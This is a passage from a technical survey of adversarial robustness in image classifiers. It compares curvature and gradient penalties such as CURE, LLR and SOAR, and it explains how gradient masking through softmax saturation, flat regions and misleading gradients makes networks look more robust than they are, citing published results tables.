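The weight $\alpha$ absorbs the factor $1/h^2$. Using the gradient instead of its sign gave almost identical results. Training on FGSM examples uses the same direction but minimises the *loss* at the perturbed input, which a network can achieve by bending the loss surface, and CURE penalises this bending.

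The step $h$ sets the distance over which the gradient must stay the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raise it from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and keep it there. Because $z$ has unit length, a step of 1.5 moves each pixel value by 0.027. The paper states a 0-to-255 pixel scale, on which this is a small fraction of one level. On a 0-to-1 scale it would be 6.9 levels, close to the attack radius. That would fit much better with the stated aim of measuring larger-scale changes in the gradient.

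They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with this objective for 20 epochs, without training on any adversarial examples. The robust accuracies are for PGD-20 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet-28-10 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, WideResNet-28-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

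CURE achieves more than four fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on both networks. On SVHN, CURE raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4% against a ten-step PGD attack with radius 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training. The Frobenius norm of the Hessian, estimated over 100 random directions, fell steadily during fine-tuning even though the penalty acts along only one direction. Robust accuracy rose as the norm fell.

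A penalty on gradients could in principle make them useless to PGD without making the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this on the WideResNet with SPSA, an attack that estimates its direction from loss values alone. SPSA caused fewer misclassifications than PGD, leaving 44.5% of images correctly classified, although it found stronger perturbations for a few images. If PGD had been failing for lack of usable gradients, SPSA should have caused more misclassifications. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 left 41.1% correctly classified.

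CURE's robustness is mostly real, since later attacks lowered its accuracy by only a few more points. Qin and colleagues measured 37.57% on a published CURE network with an attack that targets every wrong class in turn. Under AutoAttack, accuracy is 38.50% on the WideResNet and 33.70% on the ResNet-18. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack, so its lead over CURE's WideResNet grows from 4.4 to 5.5 points. On the WideResNet, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack was again weaker than the gradient-based parts.

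Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap to adversarial training comes either from higher-order effects or from poor choices of $h$ and $\alpha$. At least part of the gap came from tuning. When Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with a smooth activation and a different learning-rate schedule, it reached 45.43% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training in the same setup.

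### Penalising the linearisation error

CURE compares gradients at two points, so it can miss a bend anywhere else in the ball. Qin and colleagues penalise the local linearity measure $\gamma$, the largest error of the first-order approximation anywhere within the radius. Their Proposition 4.1 says that for every perturbation $\delta$ in the ball,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;|g\cdot\delta|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

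The inequality follows from adding and subtracting $g\cdot\delta$ inside the absolute value on the left and applying the triangle inequality. This bounds the left side by $|g\cdot\delta|$ plus the linearisation error at $\delta$, which is at most $\gamma$ by definition.

Both terms have to be small, and for a general function each can be small without the other. A steep plane has $\gamma=0$, yet its value rises by $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. A function with a zero gradient at the image can still rise by as much as $\gamma$. The local linearity regulariser, LLR, therefore penalises both:

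$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|g\cdot\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}| .$$

Here $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation has the largest error. Training finds it with a few PGD steps that maximise the linearisation error instead of the loss. The last term limits the slope only along this perturbation, so it is weaker than a full gradient penalty.

With cross-entropy the last term is partly redundant. Qin and colleagues show this with a quadratic approximation, but there is a shorter argument that needs only the fact that the loss is never negative. Take the step $\delta$ that raises the linear model most, by $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, and go the opposite way. The loss at $x-\delta$ is at most $\ell(x)-\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\gamma$, and it can't be below zero, so

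$$\varepsilon\|g\|_*\le\ell(x)+\gamma,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\le 2\,\ell(x)+2\,\gamma .$$

An image with a clean loss of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.1 has a worst-case loss of at most 0.4, which is below the 0.69 at which errors become possible. A loss that is low at the centre of the ball and nearly linear throughout it cannot have a steep slope.

The experiments partly support this. With the $\gamma$ term alone, a Wide-ResNet-28-8 reached 49.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, and adding the slope term raised this to 51.13%. On ImageNet the slope term raised robust accuracy more, from 41.3% to 47.0%. ImageNet networks have a higher clean loss, so the inequality limits the slope less.

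For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues trained four methods on a Wide-ResNet-40-8, all with the softplus activation, because the theory needs a smooth loss. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The attacks used 200 steps and 20 random starts at 8/255:

| Method | Clean | Attack towards the strongest wrong class | Attack on each wrong class in turn |
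| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training is slightly ahead under the weaker attack, and LLR is ahead by three points under the stronger one. LLR's accuracy drops only about two points from the weaker attack to the stronger, as one would expect if its loss surface is closer to linear. AutoAttack later measured 52.84% on the LLR network, which was the only one of 49 deterministic defences whose published figure AutoAttack did not lower.

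On ImageNet the advantage was larger. With a ResNet-152 and perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training 39.7%, with clean accuracies of 72.7% and 69.2%. The robust accuracies were measured on the first 1,000 test images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, too little to explain the 7.3-point gap. LLR also trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors, because it used 2 attack steps per update instead of 30.

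At 16/255, the method's robust accuracy was 6.1%, about the same as the 6.3% of adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was only 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. If the curvature stays the same, quadrupling the radius multiplies the quadratic part of $\gamma$ by 16, so the penalty forces a much flatter function. Qin and colleagues think the radius itself is unreasonable. In one attacked photograph of a bobsled, the perturbation erased the curb beside the track and added faint objects to the white background. Every method they tested stayed below 8% robust accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about linearity in particular.

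As a test of cause, LLR's success has a weakness. On a training image that the network already fits well, both $\ell(x)$ and $g$ are close to zero, and $\gamma$ is then simply the worst-case loss. Penalising it comes close to adversarial training under another name. But the two methods differ when the loss surface is jagged, and there the comparison is more telling. Qin and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and another with the $\gamma$ term alone, using two PGD steps in both cases. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained network kept 0% and the other 44.5%. A weak search is enough if the objective punishes the irregularities that would defeat it. (With a single step, the $\gamma$ term gave only 1.6%.)

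### Penalising a second-order upper bound

Ma and colleagues took a more literal approach with SOAR, which penalises an upper bound on the quadratic model of the loss. They first put the gradient and the Hessian into one matrix,

$$B=\begin{bmatrix}H&g\\ g^\top&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta=\tfrac12\,\delta'^\top B\,\delta'-\tfrac12\quad\text{with }\ \delta'=(\delta,1).$$

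For an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of $d$ pixel values, the squared length of $\delta'$ is at most $d\varepsilon^2+1$. The quadratic form can't exceed this number times the spectral norm of $B$, and the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm. Estimating the Frobenius norm with random vectors $z$, as in CURE, leads to their Proposition 1:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta\Big)\;\le\;\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Bz\|-\tfrac12 .$$

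The average length of $Bz$ can be up to 20% below the Frobenius norm, so the bound needs an extra factor of about 1.25 to hold in general. Unlike CURE's penalty, this one covers the gradient as well as the curvature.

A network trained with the early version of the penalty, which networks evaded by becoming overconfident, kept 89.24% accuracy under PGD-20. Its accuracy was only 2.86% when Ma and colleagues attacked it with perturbations made for a different, undefended network. To make the penalty work, they had to evaluate it away from the clean image, start from a trained network, remove that network's batch normalisation layers and cap the penalty at 10.

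For a small ResNet-10, the table compares this final version with adversarial training and a first-order version that penalises only the gradient at the same shifted point. All attacks use a radius of 8/255. The targeted Auto-PGD attack is the part of AutoAttack that works on the logits instead of the cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Targeted Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
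| Adversarial | 80.64% | 42.86% | 38.99% | 47.84% |
| First-order penalty | 65.84% | 32.28% | 27.56% | 35.92% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 18.25% | 35.94% |

Under PGD-20, the second-order penalty looks far better than adversarial training, and its accuracy is still 54.69% after 1,000 PGD steps. Against the logit-based attack, however, it does worse than the first-order penalty it was meant to improve on. The gap between attacks is even larger for $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 1.74, where accuracy is 51.37% under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy and 0.97% under the targeted version.

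Ma and colleagues offer three explanations: SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy, it may partly mask gradients, and the second-order bound may be too loose at the full radius. The network's high confidence supports the first two. Its average top probability on test images was 97.7%, compared with 70.3% after adversarial training, and at high confidence the gradients of the cross-entropy are very small while those of the logits are not. They also point out that if SOAR only masked gradients, the network would have had no robustness to Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

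The penalty also measures curvature over too short a distance. Its finite difference uses a step of $h=0.01$ in a random direction, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so a typical pixel value changes by only about a twentieth of a level. The ball has a radius of eight levels, and the loss can bend elsewhere within it. SOAR's failure is therefore stronger evidence against penalties that measure curvature so locally than against the idea that low curvature produces robustness.

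Ma and colleagues also tried to reproduce CURE and LLR, but could not match CURE's published figures even with the available code. This does not undermine the AutoAttack results, which came from networks that the original researchers had trained. But methods that penalise derivatives appear to be delicate, and one group may be unable to reproduce another's success.

### Varying curvature and gradient separately

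Srinivas and colleagues lowered curvature through the architecture, which let them leave the gradient of the whole network alone. Their method rests on a fact about compositions that is easiest to see in one dimension. If $f(x)=f_2(f_1(x))$, then differentiating twice and dividing by $f'$ gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'}=\frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\,f_1'+\frac{f_1''}{f_1'} .$$

The normalised curvature of the composed function is thus at most the sum of the layers' normalised curvatures, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. They prove a similar bound for full networks, with the layer widths as extra factors. Linear layers have no curvature, so controlling the curvature of the activation functions and the slopes of the linear layers is enough to limit the network's normalised curvature.

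For the activations, Srinivas and colleagues use a shifted softplus,

$$s(u)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{\beta u}}{2},$$

whose normalised curvature never exceeds $\beta$. A large $\beta$ makes it almost a ReLU. As $\beta$ goes to zero, it becomes the straight line $u/2$, whereas an ordinary softplus would grow without limit. Each layer learns its own $\beta$ and pays a penalty for a high one. Convolutions and fully connected layers have a fixed maximum slope of 1, and batch normalisation layers have a learned cap on their slope, also with a penalty. None of these penalties depends on the images, so training takes only 1.6 times as long as usual. An ablation found that the activations alone reduced curvature slightly more than the whole package.

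They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with low curvature, with a gradient penalty, and with both. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD at $\ell_2$ radii of 0.1 and 0.2:

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
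| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Low curvature without a small gradient is not enough for robustness. The low-curvature network has almost the same normalised curvature as the adversarially trained one, yet it is barely more robust than an ordinary network. Under a stronger targeted attack, accuracy was 22.1% for the ordinary network and 23.7% for the low-curvature one.

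The bound that Srinivas and colleagues prove accounts for this. If the normalised curvature is at most $C$ throughout a ball of radius $r$, the logarithm of the gradient norm changes at a rate of at most $C$, so the gradient can grow by a factor of at most $e^{rC}$. From this they derive

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;r\,\|g\|\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\,rC\,e^{rC}\Big).$$

The gradient norm multiplies every term, so lowering $C$ to zero still leaves the full linear rise $r\|g\|$. This is consistent with the success of the $\gamma$ term alone in LLR, because $\gamma$ is an absolute error over the whole ball, and keeping both it and the clean loss low forces the gradient down. Normalised curvature is relative to the gradient, so it puts no limit on the gradient's size.

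The upper bound shows that a small gradient and low curvature are together sufficient for robustness, but it can't show that low curvature is necessary, which is what Srinivas and colleagues conclude from it. The bound is also very loose at the measured averages, because with $C=25$ and $r=0.1$ it allows a rise of 16 times the linear estimate.

Their measurements are better evidence that curvature matters. The network with both treatments is more robust than the one with only a gradient penalty, by 0.8 points at a radius of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. A smaller gradient cannot explain this, because its gradient is slightly larger, 9.9 against 8.9. Its normalised curvature, however, is less than a third as high. The benefit also grows with the radius, as it should if it comes from higher-order terms. Without the gradient penalty, lowering the curvature gained between 1.2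 and 2.2 points, with no such growth. Of all the experiments here, this comparison is the strongest evidence that curvature itself causes vulnerability once the gradient is small.

The effect is modest, but the largest radius tested was 0.2, less than half of the usual 0.5, and curvature should matter more at larger radii. The experiment also had no network with a small gradient and unreduced curvature, because the gradient penalty also cut the normalised curvature by two thirds. The 61.1% in the table therefore overstates what a small gradient achieves by itself.

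CURE's row is awkward for the claim that CURE works by lowering curvature. It has the same gradient norm as the gradient penalty, somewhat higher curvature and nearly the same robustness. On these networks CURE seems to act largely as a gradient penalty. Its formula suggests why. When a network fits a training image well, $\nabla\ell(x)$ is close to zero, and

$$\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2\approx\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)\big\|^2 ,$$

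which is a gradient penalty at a perturbed point. This may be a good thing to penalise, since robustness requires a small gradient across the ball and not only at its centre. But it means that CURE's success on CIFAR-10 cannot be credited to curvature alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had concluded from it that reduced curvature is the driving effect of adversarial training and no mere by-product. The evidence supports a weaker statement, that keeping the gradient small over a distance is enough for most of the robustness.

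Adding an explicit gradient penalty to CURE raised accuracy under the stronger targeted attack from 50.1% to 60.8%, above the 55.2% of adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by nearly two points. The adversarial training in this comparison was mild, so the result does not show that the combination would outperform adversarial training at standard radii.

### Lowering curvature through the learning rate

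These methods all add a penalty or change the architecture, but Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a larger learning rate alone lowers the input-space curvature. Their argument uses the weight Hessian. Near a minimum with curvature $a$ in the weights, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta a$, which pushes the weights away if $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Training with a large learning rate can therefore settle only where the loss is fairly flat in the weights.

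The link from weights to inputs is short for a fully connected first layer. The layer computes $Wx$, so changing $x$ and changing $W$ affect the rest of the network through the same numbers. Let $A$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to those numbers. The input Hessian is $W^\top AW$, and the top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to $W$ is $\|x\|^2$ times that of $A$. It follows that

$$\lambda_{\max}(H_{\text{input}})\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\;\lambda_{\max}(H_{\text{weights}})$$

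for the loss on a single image, provided that the top eigenvalue of $A$ is not negative. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine such ratios over all layers. Their Proposition 1 states that, on average over the randomness of training, a larger learning rate leads to a lower top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. It assumes a smooth loss, training that is close to convergence, and a combined ratio that does not become less favourable as the learning rate rises.

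The argument depends heavily on this last assumption. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the weight Hessian and the ratio but not the input Hessian, so flatness in the weights implies little about flatness in the input unless the ratio is controlled. Under adversarial training, weight curvature and input curvature even move in opposite directions.

The experiments concern attribution maps, which use the input gradient to show which pixels influenced a prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how far an attacker could turn the direction of this gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2, while penalising changes in the network's output. For a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, a larger learning rate reduced the average turn from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. An explicit gradient penalty reached 0.11 and 84% with about four times the computation.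 For a vision transformer, the larger learning rate reduced the average turn from 0.11 to 0.07.

These gains take little compute, but they are not gains in robust accuracy. The measure depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. Low normalised curvature limits how fast the gradient can turn. On CIFAR-100, the low-curvature networks had a normalised curvature four times lower than ordinary networks, but PGD fooled them almost as often.

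## Small gradients that conceal adversarial examples

Most attacks used to measure robust accuracy follow the input gradient, so training that shrinks this gradient affects both the network and the measurement, and can make a network look robust when it is not.

### What counts as gradient masking

A network masks its gradients at a given radius when adversarial examples exist within that radius but gradient-based attacks do not find them. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that this can happen intentionally or not, and reserves the term "gradient obfuscation" for defences whose design causes it. Masking also comes in degrees, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) stresses, because it can hide adversarial examples for some images but not others.

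*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how common the problem was by breaking seven of the nine defences it examined, all of which a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. It distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients: those that are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the pixel values; those that vary at random; and those that vanish or explode.

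An earlier paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), used the term more broadly, for any defence that protects only against very small perturbations. Its attack trains a substitute network to imitate the target, makes adversarial examples for the substitute and tries them on the target. Up to 71.25% of these examples succeeded against a network trained on one-step adversarial examples of size 0.15, but the attack no longer worked when the training examples had size 0.3.

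The narrower definition excludes two failures that also involve small gradients. In the first, the network is robust only at small radii. Ordinary attacks find its adversarial examples at larger radii, so the measured accuracy is right at every radius. In the second, a gradient penalty is so strong that the network hardly learns. A network that gives the same output for every image has a gradient of zero and really can't be attacked, but its low accuracy on clean images shows that it is useless. Ross and Doshi-Velez produced networks close to this in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, where the heaviest penalties led to the same accuracy on clean and attacked images.

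### A saturated softmax

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p-y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$ as the correct class's margin $m$ over the others grows, as in the earlier linear classifier example. The shrinkage alone would not stop an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient.

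Finite precision causes this problem. With 32-bit numbers, the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1 once the margin $m$ exceeds about 17, so that class's term in the gradient is zero. The other probabilities become zero at a margin somewhere between 87 and 104. The whole gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack does not change the image.

Large weights produce such margins, as they did in that example. Defensive distillation has much the same effect. It trains the network on logits divided by a constant (50 in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments) and drops the division after training. On two of their three datasets, the gradients that FGSM uses vanished, and the supposed adversarial examples were usually identical to the original images. Perturbations made for other networks still fooled the distilled networks at least as easily as they fooled undefended ones.

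Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* that ordinary networks can saturate too. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. The images on which the attack failed had an average logit margin of 18.7 and an average gradient norm of 0.03, compared with 7.2 and 2.07 for those on which it succeeded.

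They then aimed the same attack at the second most likely class. A confident network has a high cross-entropy for that class, so the gradient is large enough to use. Accuracy fell from 14.0% to 3.1%. Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the loss worked almost as well, reducing accuracy to 3.5%.

Taking more PGD steps does not solve the problem. For a version of the network with four times as many units per layer, changing the target class lowered accuracy under PGD by 19.6 points at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. Such errors can also distort comparisons between networks. Among networks trained with weight decay, the widest seemed 10.1 points more robust than the narrowest under PGD, but only 0.4 points more robust after correction.

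A loss computed directly from the logits avoids saturation. Lee and Chandrakasan ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. It succeeded on every image when it minimised a difference of logits, and on 88.6% when it used cross-entropy. Perturbations transferred from another model also work because they do not need the target's gradient. Gradient-free search works too if it compares logits rather than cross-entropy values, which are all zero.

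### A flat spot beside a steep rise

A loss surface can also be truly flat at the image and steep farther out, as in the earlier example of a ReLU unit that switches on at nine tenths of the radius. An attack that takes one step from the image then uses a gradient with no information about the rise. Taking more steps helps if there is even a slight slope towards the steep region.

Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with weight decay that grew tenfold every 40 epochs, and attacked it with PGD at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. With five steps, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture without regularisation. With 100 steps, the regularised network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so the heavy weight decay had only made the attack need more steps.

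A better starting point also speeds up the attack. One option is to start PGD along the approximate top eigenvector of the input Hessian, the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. Estimating this direction takes two gradient computations. With five gradient computations in total, this start lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and a start based on a quasi-Newton method lowered it to 3.60%. Attackers can therefore use curvature to escape a region where the gradient is uninformative.

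If the surface is exactly flat up to the start of the rise, neither steps nor restarts are likely to help, because a random starting point would have to land on the rise. In an $\ell_2$ ball with 3,072 dimensions, the region beyond nine tenths of the radius in one particular direction makes up less than $10^{-1100}$ of the volume. Random search has the same difficulty, and a logit-difference loss is no better because the logits are also flat. A perturbation transferred from another network can still succeed, since finding it does not require a slope in the target network.

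### A gradient that points the wrong way

The gradient may also be perfectly usable and lead away from the adversarial example. Let $s$ be the position on a line through the image, with an allowed range from $-1$ to $1$, and suppose that the loss is

$$\ell(s)=\begin{cases}0.1-0.1s & \text{if } s\le 0,\\ 0.1-0.1s+s^2 & \text{if } s>0.\end{cases}$$

At the image, where $s=0$, the slope is $-0.1$, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves left. The loss on the left reaches only 0.2, well below the 0.69 at which errors become possible, but at the right edge it is 1.0. FGSM fails, and so does PGD started at the image, however many steps it takes, because the loss on the left keeps rising toward the left edge.

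Random restarts solve this case because any starting point to the right of 0.05 leads uphill to the right edge. Each random start therefore succeeds 47.5% of the time, and ten starts all fail about once in 600 attempts. Gradient-free search and transferred perturbations also work, because neither depends on the slope at the image. In thousands of dimensions, a random start may be much less likely to succeed, so attacks use several.

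ReLU networks have a mild form of this problem. The gradient includes only the units that are on at the current point, but a perturbation switches some units on or off. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units. Max-pooling passes on only the largest input in each window, and the same step changed which input was largest in 20.6% of the windows.

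Their correction leaves the network unchanged but computes the gradient as if each ReLU were a softplus, so that units close to switching on also contribute. For a WideResNet on SVHN at 4/255, this lowered accuracy under FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7%, but under PGD only from 4.1% to 3.8%. A few misleading units affect PGD less because it takes smaller steps. Single-step adversarial training can make the gradient much more misleading, so that FGSM fails almost completely.

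### Gradient penalties as defences

Ross and Doshi-Velez gave the first thorough test of gradient penalties as a defence. They penalised the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient in small convolutional networks for MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They compared these networks with others that were undefended, distilled or adversarially trained on FGSM examples. They concluded that the penalty increased robustness at least as much as adversarial training, and that combining the two worked better still.

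This conclusion rests mainly on transferred attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez made one-step examples for each network and tested them on all the others. The penalised networks resisted other networks' examples best at large radii, but Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", meaning attacks that use the network's own gradient. They also chose the strength of the penalty by the network's accuracy on transferred FGSM examples.

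They ran iterated attacks but did not report accuracy under them as a measure of robustness, on the grounds that the attacked images often looked like the class the attacker was aiming for. Instead, they asked 11 people to label the images. For MNIST, people chose the attacker's class for 16.4% of the images made to fool penalised networks and 2.0% of those made to fool ordinary ones. This suggests that fooling a penalised network takes a more visible change, but it does not measure robust accuracy at a fixed radius.

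Two of their observations are evidence against gradient masking. The penalised networks gave small but nonzero probabilities to the wrong classes, so their softmax had not saturated. Adversarial examples made from the penalised networks' gradients also fooled all the other networks, which would be very unlikely if those gradients were useless.

Lee and Chandrakasan put the question directly. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of penalty and measured its accuracy before and after correcting the attack. An image counted as correctly classified only if it survived all five versions of PGD:

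1. Plain PGD from a random start.
2. PGD started along the approximate top eigenvector.
3. PGD aimed at the second most likely class.
4. Both changes together.
5. Both changes, with softplus in place of ReLU when computing gradients.

The uncorrected attack had five random starts, to make the comparison fair, and each PGD run used nine gradient computations. The results below are for a radius of 4/255, with accuracy before and after correction:

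| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 91.65% | 21.90% → 5.94% | 0.02% → 0% |
| Excessive weight decay | 91.52% | 47.83% → 36.46% | 1.85% → 0.63% |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34% | 31.50% → 9.86% | 7.50% → 2.25% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.75% | 24.93% → 23.18% | 12.80% → 12.79% |
| Adversarial | 82.67% | 67.62% → 66.46% | 65.58% → 64.82% |

Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, lost more than two thirds of its apparent robustness to PGD. The gradient penalty lost a hundredth of a percentage point. Its robustness on CIFAR-10 was real by this test, but there was little of it, and it disappeared quickly as the radius grew:

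| Radius | Gradient penalty, PGD | Adversarial training, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 49.14% → 48.93% | 75.03% → 74.64% |
| 4/255 | 12.80% → 12.79% | 65.58% → 64.82% |
| 8/255 | 0.33% → 0.25% | 46.89% → 45.80% |

This network is clearly robust only at small radii. PGD finds the adversarial examples at 8/255 without any correction. The small gradient at the image keeps the loss low nearby, but the gradient grows farther away.

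The same experiments show why the transferred attacks of Ross and Doshi-Velez made the penalty look so effective. At 4/255, the penalised network kept between 73% and 85% accuracy on PGD examples made for six other networks, but only 12.8% when attacked directly. It does resist other networks' examples, but an attacker who knows the network, or can imitate it well, does not need them.

The penalty did worse on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. At a radius of 2/255, correcting the attack lowered the penalised network's accuracy under PGD from 14.52% to 8.66%, so masking accounted for about 40% of its apparent robustness. The unregularised network's accuracy fell from 8.50% to 5.30%. The benefit of the penalty therefore shrank from 6.0 points to 3.4, and that of a weaker penalty shrank from 4.4 points to 1.4.

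The penalties on TinyImageNet had weights of 0.05 and 0.01, compared with 1.0 on CIFAR-10. A plausible explanation is that they were too weak to keep the softmax from saturating, as it also did in the unregularised network. On SVHN, where the weight was again 1.0, correction lowered the accuracy of a penalised WideResNet only from 35.5% to 35.1%.

All the corrected figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan estimated how loose such bounds can be on networks trained for provable robustness, where other methods can verify the answer. For a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, verification guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 22.40%, and the corrected attack gave 22.86%. For an MNIST network, the exact robust accuracy was 52.40% and the corrected attack gave 54.09%, so it missed adversarial examples for 1.7% of the images. These networks differ from those trained with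 gradient penalties, and an attack that uses nine gradient computations is fairly weak by current standards. Later work has tested gradient-penalised networks with AutoAttack, and some of them remained robust.

### Robustness scores computed from local gradients

When attacks are unreliable, one alternative is to compute a robustness score from gradients. CLEVER does this using the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival class's. If the gap at the image is $f$ and the norm of its gradient is at most $K$ throughout a ball around the image, no perturbation that stays inside the ball and is shorter than $f/K$ can close the gap. CLEVER estimates $K$ by computing the gradient at many random points near the image and extrapolating from the largest gradient norms.

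*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that masked gradients make CLEVER overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A security guarantee needs a number that never overstates this distance, and Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER therefore has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to improve on, which also overstate the distance when they fail.

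In response, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that the score uses logits, which do not saturate, and that its random points are likely to lie outside any small region of masked gradients. It acknowledges that layers without a useful derivative remain a concern. For example, the output of a layer that rounds pixel values is constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero. The paper treats that case separately.

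The reply covers a saturated softmax and a small flat spot around the image, but not a steep rise that occupies a tiny share of the ball. Random points almost never land on such a rise, so the estimate of $K$ misses it. Singla and Feizi, and Entesari and colleagues, derive the curvature bounds in their certificates from the weights. These bounds hold at every point, so the objection does not apply to them.

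### Recent cases

Masking still misleads researchers. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The images are 40 by 50 pixels and there are only two classes, so the networks become extremely confident.

For one of their convolutional networks, a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the gradient on the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images. They traced this to the arithmetic. For one image, with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, the wrong class had a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$, which the computation turned into zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a usable gradient. The lower-precision number format that graphics processors use for speed can make such zeros more common.

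They compared cross-entropy attacks with a version of Auto-PGD that follows the difference between the two logits. These are the ResNet-20's accuracies:

| Attack | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Auto-PGD, logit difference | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

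At a radius of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, for example by turning a blank bubble into a filled one, so 100% accuracy at that radius can only mean the attack is broken. The logit-difference attack also shows that this network is quite robust at small radii, so masking and real robustness can occur together.

The ResNet-20's true robustness was much worse when the training data also included ambiguous marks. Its accuracy at 4/255 fell to 16.8% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and to 0% under the logit-difference version. Lee and Chandrakasan had reported masking in networks without a defence in 2020, although Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe it.

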